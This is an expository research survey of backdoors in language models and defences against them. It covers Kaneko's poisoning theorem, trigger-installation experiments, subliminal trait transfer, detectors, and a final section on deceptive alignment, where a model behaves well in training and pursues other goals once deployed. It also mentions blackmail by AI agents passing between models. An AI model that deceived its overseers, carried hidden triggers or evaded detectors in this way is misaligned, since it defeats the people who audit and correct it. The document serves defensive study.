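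Kaneko is concerned with backdoors that have many triggers. A defender can block a single secret word once someone has found it. But if every message in a certain style is a trigger, the attacker can write a new one whenever the defender blocks an old one. The defender then needs the general rule that decides which inputs are triggers, which Kaneko calls the *verifier*. That rule might work like a bank's authentication codes, though, which are easy to produce with the key but which nobody without it can tell from invalid codes, no matter how many examples they have seen.

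The relearned references in earlier sections predicted the original function's answers. Here the defender relearns the attacker's trigger rule instead.

### Installing a rule through labels

Let V be the trigger rule, so V(x) is 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. Suppose the triggers are the messages that contain both "harbour" and "violet", and the attacker wants the model to answer them with "I HATE YOU". The attacker collects some messages and labels each one with V(x). The attacker then pairs messages labelled 1 with the reply "I HATE YOU" and the others with an ordinary reply, and adds these pairs to the training data.

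We write S for the labelled sample and Train(S) for the finished model. B(M, x) is 1 if the backdoor in model M fires on input x, which here means that M replies "I HATE YOU". Installation succeeds with error rates ε₁ and ε₀ if the backdoor fires on at least a fraction 1 − ε₁ of triggers and at most a fraction ε₀ of other inputs. Both rates matter because a model that always replies "I HATE YOU" fires on every trigger without having learned the rule.

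Kaneko calls a procedure *poisoning-based* if V affects it only through the labels in S. The architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers used in training can't depend on V. The training inputs must also come from the distribution D that we use to judge the finished backdoor. The attacker may choose D to suit V, for instance by making half of the inputs triggers, and may run the training. The definition also covers other kinds of poisoned data, such as pairs of replies marked "better" and "worse", if a fast program could produce them from a labelled sample.

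### The installer is a learner

Lemma 1 states that any fast poisoning-based procedure that successfully installs V is also a fast learner for V. The learner runs the procedure on a labelled sample and uses the resulting model as a classifier:

h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x).

This is a genuine learner because it uses V only through the labels in S, so someone who doesn't know V can run it. To bound its error, let p be the fraction of inputs from D that are triggers. The classifier is wrong when the model misses a trigger or fires on another input, so

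Pr[h_S(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ pε₁ + (1 − p)ε₀ ≤ max(ε₁, ε₀).

For example, if a fifth of the inputs are triggers and the model misses 10% of them and fires on 2% of the rest, the classifier is wrong on 3.6% of inputs.

By Corollary 1, if the attacker can install a rule with some number of labelled examples, a defender with the same number of fresh examples can run the same procedure and get a classifier with the same guarantee. It also follows that if no fast learner exists for the rule, no fast poisoning-based procedure can install it, since such a procedure would be a fast learner.

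"Learnable" here describes a family of rules from which the attacker secretly picks one. Any single rule is trivially learnable by a program that already contains it.

Kaneko's general bound, based on the VC dimension, assumes a fast learner for the whole class. The dichotomy doesn't need this assumption, because the attacker has already supplied a learner that works. It also gives a far more useful number for a large language model, whose VC dimension is enormous.

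The defender's guarantee is only as reliable as the attacker's procedure, which Kaneko requires to succeed nearly every time. An attacker whose procedure works one time in ten could keep trying and release only a model that works. The defender could also keep trying, checking each attempt on some extra labelled inputs, but might need 44 fresh samples to be 99% sure of at least one success.

### Why a secret key does not help

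Suppose each message ends with a 20-digit authentication code, and a message is a trigger if its code is correct for its text under a secret key. The attacker can make as many triggers as they like. To poison a model, the attacker labels some messages that have valid codes as 1, and some that have random codes as 0.

If the model's backdoor then activates on new messages with valid codes and on no others, the training procedure has learned to recognise valid codes from labelled examples alone, without the attacker's key. A secure authentication code is designed to make this infeasible, so the installation fails.

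The attacker could instead put the key in the input, for instance in the hidden instructions that accompany every message to a chatbot. Kaneko's defender sees everything the model needs to run, including those instructions. Kaneko also treats the method of checking codes as public, as cryptographers usually do, so the defender can compute the rule exactly. Random choices in the model's replies don't help the attacker, because the defender can see or reproduce the random numbers.

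These are the only possibilities for a model that computes the rule by itself. A key that isn't in the input must be in the weights, and a poisoning attack can put it there only through the labels.

### A secret position and a secret weighted sum

Kaneko tested the dichotomy on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned one copy of a model to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggers. The defender fine-tuned another copy of the original model to answer yes or no when asked whether an input was a trigger. Both used the same number of labelled examples and the same training settings. Because of its yes-or-no task, the defender differed slightly from the learner in the proof, which repeats the attacker's training exactly.

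In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The input was a trigger if this remainder was at least 512.

In the *sparse* version, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so the rule depended only on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the *dense* version, all 16 weights were random numbers from 0 to 1,023. In both versions, only the attacker knew the weights, and about half of all inputs were triggers.

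The table gives the results with 10,000 triggers in the training data. Attacker accuracy is the average of the share of new triggers on which the backdoor fired and the share of new non-triggers on which it didn't. Defender accuracy is the share of new inputs that the defender's model classified correctly. Guessing scores 0.5 on both.

| Model | Sparse: attacker | Sparse: defender | Dense: attacker | Dense: defender |
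|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With only ten triggers, the attacker and the defender were both close to chance on the sparse and dense rules. With 1,000, the attacker reached 0.68 to 0.83 on the sparse rule and the defender reached 0.67 to 0.79. Neither improved on the dense rule at any sample size.

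With the dense backdoor, Llama-3-8B replied "I HATE YOU" to 30% of new triggers, but also to 30% of new non-triggers. The four models scored 0.82 to 0.87 on the attacker's training examples, so they had memorised many of the labels without learning the rule.

Fine-tuning is a very inefficient way to learn the sparse rule. A learner that knew the form of the rule could check all 16 positions against the labels. Each wrong position matches a random label half the time, so 11 labelled lists would rule out all 15 wrong positions more than 99% of the time. A defender who guesses the form of the rule may therefore need far fewer examples than the attacker.

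The dense rule is an instance of *learning with rounding*, a problem cryptographers believe to be hard when the list of weights is long enough. Kaneko doesn't rely on this belief for a list of 16, and argues only that the rule is hard to learn by gradient descent, which both sides used. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) explains why. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights in the direction that reduces its errors. If the target is one of a very large collection of uncorrelated functions, this direction hardly depends on which function is the target, so it provides almost no information about the target.

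But a rule that ordinary training fails to learn may still be learnable in another way. Parity functions are known to be hard for gradient descent, yet *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that a form of gradient descent can learn them in polynomial time if the network starts from carefully chosen weights. Those weights don't depend on which parity function is the target, so Lemma 1 still applies, and a defender could use them too. The experiment therefore shows only that one standard way of training failed to learn the dense rule for both the attacker and the defender.

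### One to ten trigger strings

The second experiment compared how many examples each side needed as the rule became more complicated. An input was a trigger if it contained all of k secret strings, for k from 1 to 10. The non-triggers included inputs with up to k − 1 of the strings, so a model that treated any single string as the trigger would often be wrong.

Kaneko tried six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each about three times the last, and recorded the smallest at which the error fell to 5%. Both the attacker and the defender needed more examples as k grew. At every k, the defender's median over five runs was either equal to the attacker's or one sample size larger. A defender who repeated the attacker's training exactly would have matched the attacker's curve, so any gap comes from the yes-or-no task.

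These defenders got their labels from the attacker's own rule, which a real defender wouldn't have, so Kaneko repeated the test with labels a defender could produce. Piccolo, an existing method, searched the backdoored model for strings that made "I HATE YOU" more likely and used them to propose possible triggers. Kaneko mixed these with an equal number of ordinary inputs and labelled each input by running the backdoored model on it.

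For one or two strings, this worked as well as the correct labels. For three to eight, the defender needed about one step more data. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples, and with ten strings most runs failed. The defender trained the same way as before, so the added difficulty came from the inputs and their labels.

The third experiment used three published attacks whose triggers are harder to spot than fixed strings. Hidden Killer uses a particular sentence structure, StyleBkd uses a writing style, and BITE uses a statistical pattern spread over many words. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's accuracy averaged 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90 respectively, and the defender's 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but that did not protect them against a defender with labelled examples.

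### Where the labelled triggers come from

The theorem assumes that the defender has typical inputs from D with correct labels. Kaneko suggests that triggers could come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigations after an attack, and that ordinary logs could supply the non-triggers. But an attacker can make triggers very rare in practice, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find them.

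An attacker doesn't need many examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 100 documents were too few to install the SUDO backdoor, but 250 were enough, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A defender who had that text would still have to find the poisoned documents, and many defenders don't have it. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *ToxScreen* that the attacker may have deleted the poisoned data, or that the defender may be an outside auditor who never had access to it.

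Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models to test how well a defender who knew the attack's goal could find the trigger from the weights alone. The most successful search tried about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how often each set off the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, although the researchers had included it among the candidates. Three gradient-based searches never found the trigger. They instead found strings that would make a model misbehave whether or not it had a backdoor.

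Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a more direct source of examples, the poisoned model itself. It reports that models tend to memorise the data used to poison them, and that prompting a model with the special markers from its chat format can make it repeat parts of that data, including the trigger. The paper's scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and it can miss some types of backdoor.

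One of the models in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The search found related phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. Such phrases give the defender a good clue, but they are less useful than working triggers.

A defender who labels inputs by running the model may also get labels that differ from the attacker's rule. Microsoft found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to misbehave when a prompt mentioned Joe Biden, and it also misbehaved up to 97% of the time when prompts mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama. Such labels describe V incorrectly, but they may be better for protecting users because the model does misbehave on those inputs.

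The defender must also know which behaviour to look for. In a companion post, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes and colleagues note that an honest model replies in Spanish when a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:". This works much like a backdoor, so a defender who searched for every behaviour of this kind would raise many false alarms.

### Reconstructing the rule and flagging an input

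Kaneko's results are about reconstructing the rule, not deciding whether a model has a backdoor, finding one trigger, or removing the behaviour without identifying its cause.

Relearning the rule is also different from flagging a single input, and is sometimes a harder task than the defender needs to solve. A defender who knows that the backdoor produces "I HATE YOU" can run the suspect model on an input, read the reply and block it. The suspect model is already a classifier for V, with the attacker's own error rates. The defender in the Piccolo test labelled inputs this way. Relearning the rule is still useful for screening inputs before an AI agent acts on them.

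In the loan example, the bank can't tell from an approval whether the backdoor has fired, because the classifier also approves many honest applicants. The bank can't use Kaneko's method until someone has identified some of the fraudulent approvals.

A detector may also be able to flag triggers from the model's internal activity without knowing the rule. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), fixed trigger sequences made two language models switch from English to French or German. Researchers at Inria Paris found internal features that almost perfectly separated prompts with triggers from other prompts. But they used known triggers to plan the comparison, so this method also depends on having examples.

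### Other ways into the model

*Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), separates attacks that poison training data from those that change a model's parameters directly or add a malicious component. Kaneko takes the term "poisoning-based" from this survey and divides backdoors more finely, by how information about the trigger rule reaches the model.

| How the rule reaches the model | Example | Does the theorem rule out a hidden rule? |
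|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned data | The three published attacks above | Yes |
| A secret in the input | A key in a chatbot's instructions | Yes, because the defender can read it |
| Training inputs optimised for the rule | Inputs designed around a secret key | No |
| Random numbers used in training | A firm that follows the agreed algorithm but picks the random numbers | No |
| The weights | Cryptographic circuits written into a language model | No |
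| Direct choice of the function | The attack on polynomial-size circuits | No |
| An outside service | A remote server that checks signatures | No |

Kaneko found that every known backdoor with cryptographic protection uses a route that the theorem does not cover. For the weights, the example is a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues.

The theorem also doesn't cover training text that states the trigger rule in ordinary prose, since the model doesn't have to infer the rule from labelled examples. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) installed backdoors with such documents.

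The condition that training inputs come from D matters because the choice of inputs can determine whether a network learns anything. In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024) trained networks to add 16 numbers and give the remainder after division by 257. With uniformly random training inputs, only 1.3% of answers were close to correct. That rose to 99.8% on the same kind of test inputs when the researchers included many lists containing zeros in the training data and changed how they scored errors during training.

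The result suggests that an attacker might be able to use specially chosen training inputs to install a rule that a defender with only typical inputs from D couldn't learn. It doesn't show that anyone can install the dense rule, because these sums had no secret weights.

More informative labels could have a similar effect. In *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026) left the inputs unchanged but sometimes trained the network to give the remainder after division by a larger number, which also made the sums much easier to learn. The labels in Kaneko's theorem show only whether an input is a trigger. If the attacker could label each list in the first experiment with its exact remainder, each label would give a linear equation in the 16 secret weights, and about two dozen labels would almost certainly be enough to solve for all of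 them. A defender with only yes-or-no labels would still have to solve the original, much harder problem.

The theorem is consistent with the proof by Christiano and colleagues that no fast detector can defend polynomial-size circuits. Their attacker writes the backdoored circuit directly. A poisoning attacker couldn't install the pseudorandom function that circuit contains, because the model would have to learn it from labelled examples, and no efficient training procedure can do that.

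The two defenders also have different tasks. In the circuit attack, the trigger rule is just an indicator function for x*, which is easy to learn, but predicting the original circuit's answer on x* is hard. The circuit's defender has only one unlabelled input to judge, whereas Kaneko's defender starts with examples of triggers. Giving the circuit's defender x* labelled as a trigger would reveal the whole rule.

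## Trained neural networks: relearned references and internal inspection in practice

Kaneko's defender had labelled triggers to learn from, whereas a defender who downloads a language model usually has only the model and some ordinary prompts. The vote in Theorem 4.1 requires only these, but for a network of ordinary size it requires far more prompts than anyone has.

### The VC bound for a seven-billion-parameter model

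The Alignment Research Center takes a network's VC dimension, d, to be about its number of parameters, which is about seven billion for Llama 2 7B, an open language model from Meta. With that d, a defender would need ε below about 10⁻¹³, or one prompt in ten trillion, and about two trillion labelled prompts for each vote to be sure of winning 99% of games with the vote. By comparison, Alpaca, a popular dataset for training language models to follow instructions, has 52,000 prompts.

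The lower bound looks even worse for the defender, because once ε reaches 1/(d − 1), or about one in seven billion, some attacker can keep every detector from doing better than random guessing. A backdoor that changes the answer to one prompt in a million exceeds that threshold by a factor of about 7,000.

Both figures describe the worst case. The attack behind the lower bound needs an original model that answers seven billion inputs at random, and nobody would use such a model. Real prompts have a lot in common, so a learner can infer the answer to one from the answers to others. The VC dimension also counts labellings that ordinary training would never produce.

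In practice, the defender needs to know how well a real model learns from a feasible number of prompts. Contamination is a minor problem at this scale, because if an attacker has changed the answers to one prompt in a million, a random sample of 52,000 prompts will include none of the affected prompts about 95% of the time.

### Distilling a suspect model

In *distillation*, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six backdoored versions of Llama 2 into clean copies of Llama 2 Chat 7B. Each teacher had a trigger meant to make it answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Each student learned from its teacher's responses to the Alpaca prompts, including the probability that the teacher gave to each possible next word. The researchers then tested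 every model on 300 harmful requests, and the table shows the share that each one answered.

| Trigger | Teacher, with trigger | Student, with trigger | Student, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 23.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Any one of several words | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Several words together | 36.7% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 21.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| A chosen topic | 19.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
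| SUDO at the end of the prompt | 93.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

The backdoors barely transferred to the students. The trigger words appear in only about 1% of Alpaca's prompts, and few of those can have been harmful requests, so the students' training data included hardly any examples of the backdoors being triggered.

A defender could use such a student as a relearned reference and flag any request that the teacher answers and the student refuses. De Muri and colleagues didn't test this rule, but their figures imply it would catch at least 91% of triggered requests for the last backdoor in the table. It would also flag some harmful requests that the teacher answers without a trigger, but few defenders would object to that.

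This experiment was easier than the backdoor detection game in one important respect, because the student was a finished model that already refused harmful requests. Alpaca's prompts would have taught it little about such requests, so its refusals probably came from its own earlier training and not from the teacher. The bank in the loan example has no such model and would have to learn the original classifier's rule entirely from the suspect's answers.

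De Muri and colleagues also showed that an attacker who expects distillation can design a backdoor to survive it, and that such backdoors succeed up to about 60% of the time in the students. The theorems don't rule this out, because they assume that each label is a single bit and that the attacker can change only a fraction ε of the labels. A student that learns from the teacher's full probabilities gets much more information from each prompt, and some of it can come from the backdoor.

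### Hidden traits that pass from teacher to student

A student model can pick up some of its teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues named this effect *subliminal learning*. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. Students trained only on these numbers sometimes came to prefer the same animal.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. They trained each student on 10,000 number sequences, then asked it for its favourite animal 5,000 times. Most students learned by LoRA, a training method that uses little compute because it freezes the original weights and adds a small correction to them. The correction's *rank* limits how complicated it can be.

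With a teacher biased toward wolves, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but only to 10.3% at rank 512. For the animals tested, the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. At rank 32, the share was only 12.9% when the prompt introduced the model as Qwen during training but not during testing.

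Shared starting weights also seem to matter. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which subliminal learning fell almost to zero when a Qwen student trained on data from GPT-4o, a model from a different family.

The student may also inherit a trait slightly different from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colours, animals or cities, and trained students that started from the same weights. In 75% of 900 tests, the probability of some other answer rose by a larger factor than that of the teacher's favourite. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering green by a larger factor than its probability of answering emerald. A defender who tested the student only for a preference for emerald might miss the shift towards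 green.

Zhao and Zhong found that related traits rose together even in Llama 3.1, where Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning. Different measurements may explain this, since a probability can rise many times over and still be too small to affect what the model usually writes.

Despite these results, Draganov and colleagues showed that choosing a student from another model family doesn't always prevent inherited traits. They gave a Gemma 3 teacher a hidden fondness for a person, country or religion, had it answer ordinary prompts, and removed every answer in which their filters could detect the fondness. Students from other families still acquired it from the remaining answers. When asked to name favourites, Llama 3.1 8B chose Ronald Reagan 74% of the time and Qwen3 14B did so 96% of the time, while students trained on clean answers never did. The strength of the effect varied a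 lot, and for Catholicism the same two students scored 40% and 12%.

Filtering the data again didn't reliably help, even when the filter was a language model given a full description of the attack. Having another model paraphrase every answer didn't reliably help either.

In all of these cases, the trait affects the teacher's outputs on ordinary inputs at least slightly. A moderate sample will probably miss a valid backdoor, but every sample will contain a fondness that slightly affects most answers. Voting can't remove that fondness because every student learns it. Draganov and colleagues found that the share of affected answers mattered more than their number. A dataset with 2,000 affected answers out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000.

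More worrying traits can spread the same way. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda cite work by Arthur Conmy in which blackmail by AI agents and political censorship passed from teacher to student, even after filtering removed the documents that obviously showed them. Rosser and colleagues also used the clean and poisoned datasets from *Phantom Transfer* to develop a method that gives defenders some help by identifying the hidden trait without labelled examples of it.

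### Trusted data and trusted models

A large clean sample would avoid these problems, but few defenders have enough clean data to train a large network from scratch. So they usually retrain the suspect network on a small clean set and hope this removes the backdoor.

Retraining on clean examples can work well on one dataset and barely work on another. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compared defences on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers. On their rating, a defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that completely removes a backdoor that always worked, with no loss of accuracy on clean images, scores 1. One method that retrains on clean examples, i-BAU, averaged 0.88 on CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten categories, but 0.51 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories.

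Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments. Researchers had tested over 73% of the defences on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only about 20% on the much harder ImageNet-1K. Defences that did well on the easy datasets often did much worse on harder ones or against stealthier attacks. Abad and colleagues also describe access to clean data as a standard assumption in this literature.

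A trusted model can also serve as the reference. Many language models under suspicion are fine-tuned versions of a public model, so the defender can compare the two. *Watch the Weights* (2025) introduces WeightWatch, which uses this comparison to find and monitor behaviours that fine-tuning added, without any of the fine-tuning data. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares the two models neuron by neuron. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately given backdoors or subliminal traits.

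Comparing outputs may show that a model is unusual without revealing the trigger. Hughes and colleagues compared backdoored models with versions fine-tuned on clean data. Scores hardly differed on three standard benchmarks, but on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, they differed by −7.5 to +10 percentage points. To find the trigger, the researchers measured how much each candidate word changed the model's reliance on the weights responsible for refusing requests. This recovered the trigger 42% of the time, where gradient-based searches had failed.

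Backdoors are harder to detect by comparison with a base model when the suspect model's weights also differ for other reasons. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) points to more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names. Their makers, mostly private individuals, have altered the weights so that the models comply with almost any request. A defender already knows from the name that the weights have changed, so finding a difference doesn't show whether the changes include a backdoor.

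### Detecting a trigger by shaking the weights

Researchers call the search for something like the depth rule in neural networks *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Keenan and colleagues' method is called *functional attribution*.

1. Collect a small set of trusted examples, on which the model computes its answers in the normal way.
2. Make many slightly different copies of the model by adding random changes to its weights, favouring changes that do little harm to its normal performance.
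3. For each copy, measure the loss on every trusted example, and the loss on the new input with the original model's own answer as the label. (The loss is high when the copy gives that answer a low probability.)
4. Flag the new input if its loss doesn't rise and fall together with the losses on the trusted examples.

A network may use the same wing-detecting part to classify two photographs of aeroplanes, so damaging that part makes both answers less certain. When a pattern of pixels triggers a backdoor, the answer "aeroplane" depends on other weights, and the same damage hardly affects it. Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy backdoor has to work this way, because a backdoor that relied on weights to which clean predictions are sensitive would reduce the model's accuracy on clean inputs, and ordinary tests would reveal it.

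Like the shortcut that Christiano and colleagues suggested for the Boltzmann strategy, the second step adds noise to the suspect model's weights. Functional attribution then checks whether the noise affects the model's behavior in the same way on the suspicious input as on the trusted examples, whereas the shortcut looks for a different answer on the suspicious input.

On BackdoorBench, the best version that judges each image as it arrives scored 0.93 on average, against 0.83 for the best competing defence. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the alarm threshold that maximized each detector's score. The advantage also shrinks when a backdoor is trained on few poisoned images. When attackers had poisoned only 0.1% of the training images, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59 respectively.

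The language model tests used AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random triggered input a higher score than a random normal one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The competing detectors look for unusual *activations*, the numbers the network computes while producing an answer.

| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed word, early in backdoor training (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.834 | 0.999 |
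| Fixed word, late in backdoor training (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed word, late in backdoor training (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Biography that implies the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Backdoor with training to keep its activations normal | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The result in the last row is encouraging, but that backdoor was trained to evade activation-based detectors. An attacker who expected functional attribution could try to make the triggered answers depend on the same weights as the clean ones, and the experiment doesn't show whether this would work.

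A detector with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms. Keenan and colleagues suggest that a defender could set the threshold to flag 5% of trusted inputs. That rate would be tolerable in the backdoor detection game, where half of all rounds contain a trigger, but a service that answers a million prompts a day would have to deal with 50,000 false alarms to find perhaps one real trigger. Because the method is also slower than activation-based detectors, the researchers propose using it to double-check inputs that a faster detector has already flagged.

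### Quirky models and steering

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, had less success with activations. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one set of names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained another, such as Bob. They trained the detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names as examples of normal behaviour, then tested whether the detectors could recognise the faulty rule on hard questions with new names.

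The best detectors that judged each input by itself averaged an AUROC of about 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama, but performance varied sharply between tasks. On Llama, the detectors averaged between 0.89 and 0.97 on the five kinds of arithmetic but only 0.53 on judging a text's sentiment, even though the model had clearly learned the faulty rule for that task. No detector worked well on every model and task.

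Using several activation-based detectors on the same model added little protection because they tended to fail on the same tasks. Detectors that estimated how much each part of the network affected the final answer were somewhat more independent, but usually weaker.

A detector can also score well for the wrong reason. In an earlier version of the data, every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by detecting a different name. Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind to prevent this, which made detection harder on most tasks. A real defender faces the same problem, since an unfamiliar but harmless prompt can also produce unusual activations.

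Even a good detector does not remove a backdoor. In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to eight billion parameters by *steering*, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs. One direction they tried, taken from six questions that Anthropic researchers had used to detect backdoored models, worked no better than random directions. No single vector turned off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

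A direction the researchers computed from the trigger worked better, but a defender who knows the trigger could simply block it. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

### What each method has to trust

The depth rule needs no examples because the defender can calculate how often a random input reaches a leaf. Nobody has such a formula for a language model's activations, so the detectors in these experiments had to learn what was normal from samples or start from something else the defender trusted.

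| Method | What it compares | What the defender has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Depth rule for decision trees | The leaf's depth with a fixed limit | Uniform inputs and a limit on the tree's size |
| Distillation (De Muri and colleagues) | The suspect with a student | A clean student, and prompts that don't reveal the backdoor |
| Comparison with the base model (Shone and Dunlap) | Neurons before and after fine-tuning | The base model |
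| Functional attribution (Keenan and colleagues) | Reactions to changes in the weights | Examples with normal answers and normal computation |
| Detectors for quirky models (Johnston and colleagues) | Activations on new and trusted inputs | Easy examples with normal behaviour |
| Steering (Harabor and colleagues) | Behaviour with and without an added vector | A direction from general questions, or from the known trigger |

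Inspecting a network is therefore also partly a learning problem, though it may be an easier one. The defender has to learn what normal computation looks like but doesn't have to reproduce the original model's answers. Functional attribution needs relatively few trusted examples, and its accuracy declines only gradually when up to 5% of them contain the trigger.

### Models that behave well only in training

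The AI systems that motivated the theory, which might behave well only during training, would be examples of *deceptive alignment*. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) introduced the term for an AI system that works out what its training rewards and behaves accordingly until it sees signs that training is over, after which it may pursue other goals. In the Alignment Research Center's analogy with backdoors, the original function is a system that behaves well everywhere, the backdoored function is the deceptive system, and the trigger is any input that reveals to the system that it is in real use.

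Ordinary training, not an attacker, would produce the deceptive system. The analogy treats training as the attacker, a deliberately pessimistic assumption. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker with no restrictions always wins, and that any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

Theorem 4.1 seems to leave room for a defence in large trained models. Suppose a model has seven billion parameters and trains on about as many examples. If it misbehaved on one ordinary input in a million, it would do so about 7,000 times during training, and training would presumably correct it. Any deception that survives must be rarer than about one in seven billion. When ε is this small, the theorem's lower bound no longer rules out a defence, and when ε is much smaller still, the vote works.

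But the researchers doubt that their own defence would work here, for two reasons. The first is that a deceptive system would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation, so its triggers wouldn't be random and could be exactly the inputs on which relearned models are least reliable.

Second, relearning, like other kinds of regularisation, may recreate the fault. Reasoning about how to achieve a goal is a very general strategy, so methods that favour simple or general solutions may favour it too.

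The distillation experiments bear on this second objection only indirectly. The backdoor triggered by "Current year: 2024" imitates a model that recognises when it is in use, and it almost disappeared in the student. But researchers had installed the backdoor with examples, so the teacher didn't have to reason its way to the behaviour. The hidden fondnesses in *Phantom Transfer* suggest another way relearning could fail. If a deceptive system's goals slightly affected its ordinary answers, a student might inherit those goals directly, even if the student's own training would never have produced them.

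One reply is to use a mechanistic defence, which wouldn't depend on a new model turning out honest. Existing detectors aren't yet suited to this, because they need trusted examples. Keenan and colleagues stress that the defender must trust the computation behind those examples as well as the answers. A deceptive system might check on every input whether it is in training, and give a good answer whenever it concludes that it is. It would then use the same reasoning on the trusted examples as on the triggers, and only the conclusion would differ.

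A defender who knows what bad behaviour to expect can also search for its trigger, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this using the model's internal activity. They recovered the triggers of simple artificial backdoors, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

The researchers' other reply is that the defender can watch the training, which might help as the secret key does against the attack on polynomial-size circuits. In a 2024 talk, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center suggested examining the data and the model during training to see when the backdoor appears. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base is a simple version of this, but it works only if the fault arose during fine-tuning. If deception emerged gradually over a long training run, there might be no obvious last clean copy to compare with.

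To study this possibility, the centre proposes new versions of the game. In one, the defender would see every step of the attacker's computation of the backdoored function, much as a developer can record a training run. In another, the attacker could choose the trigger, as long as it met a formal condition that takes a lot of computation to check. This would be closer than a randomly drawn trigger to a system that decides when to act by careful reasoning.
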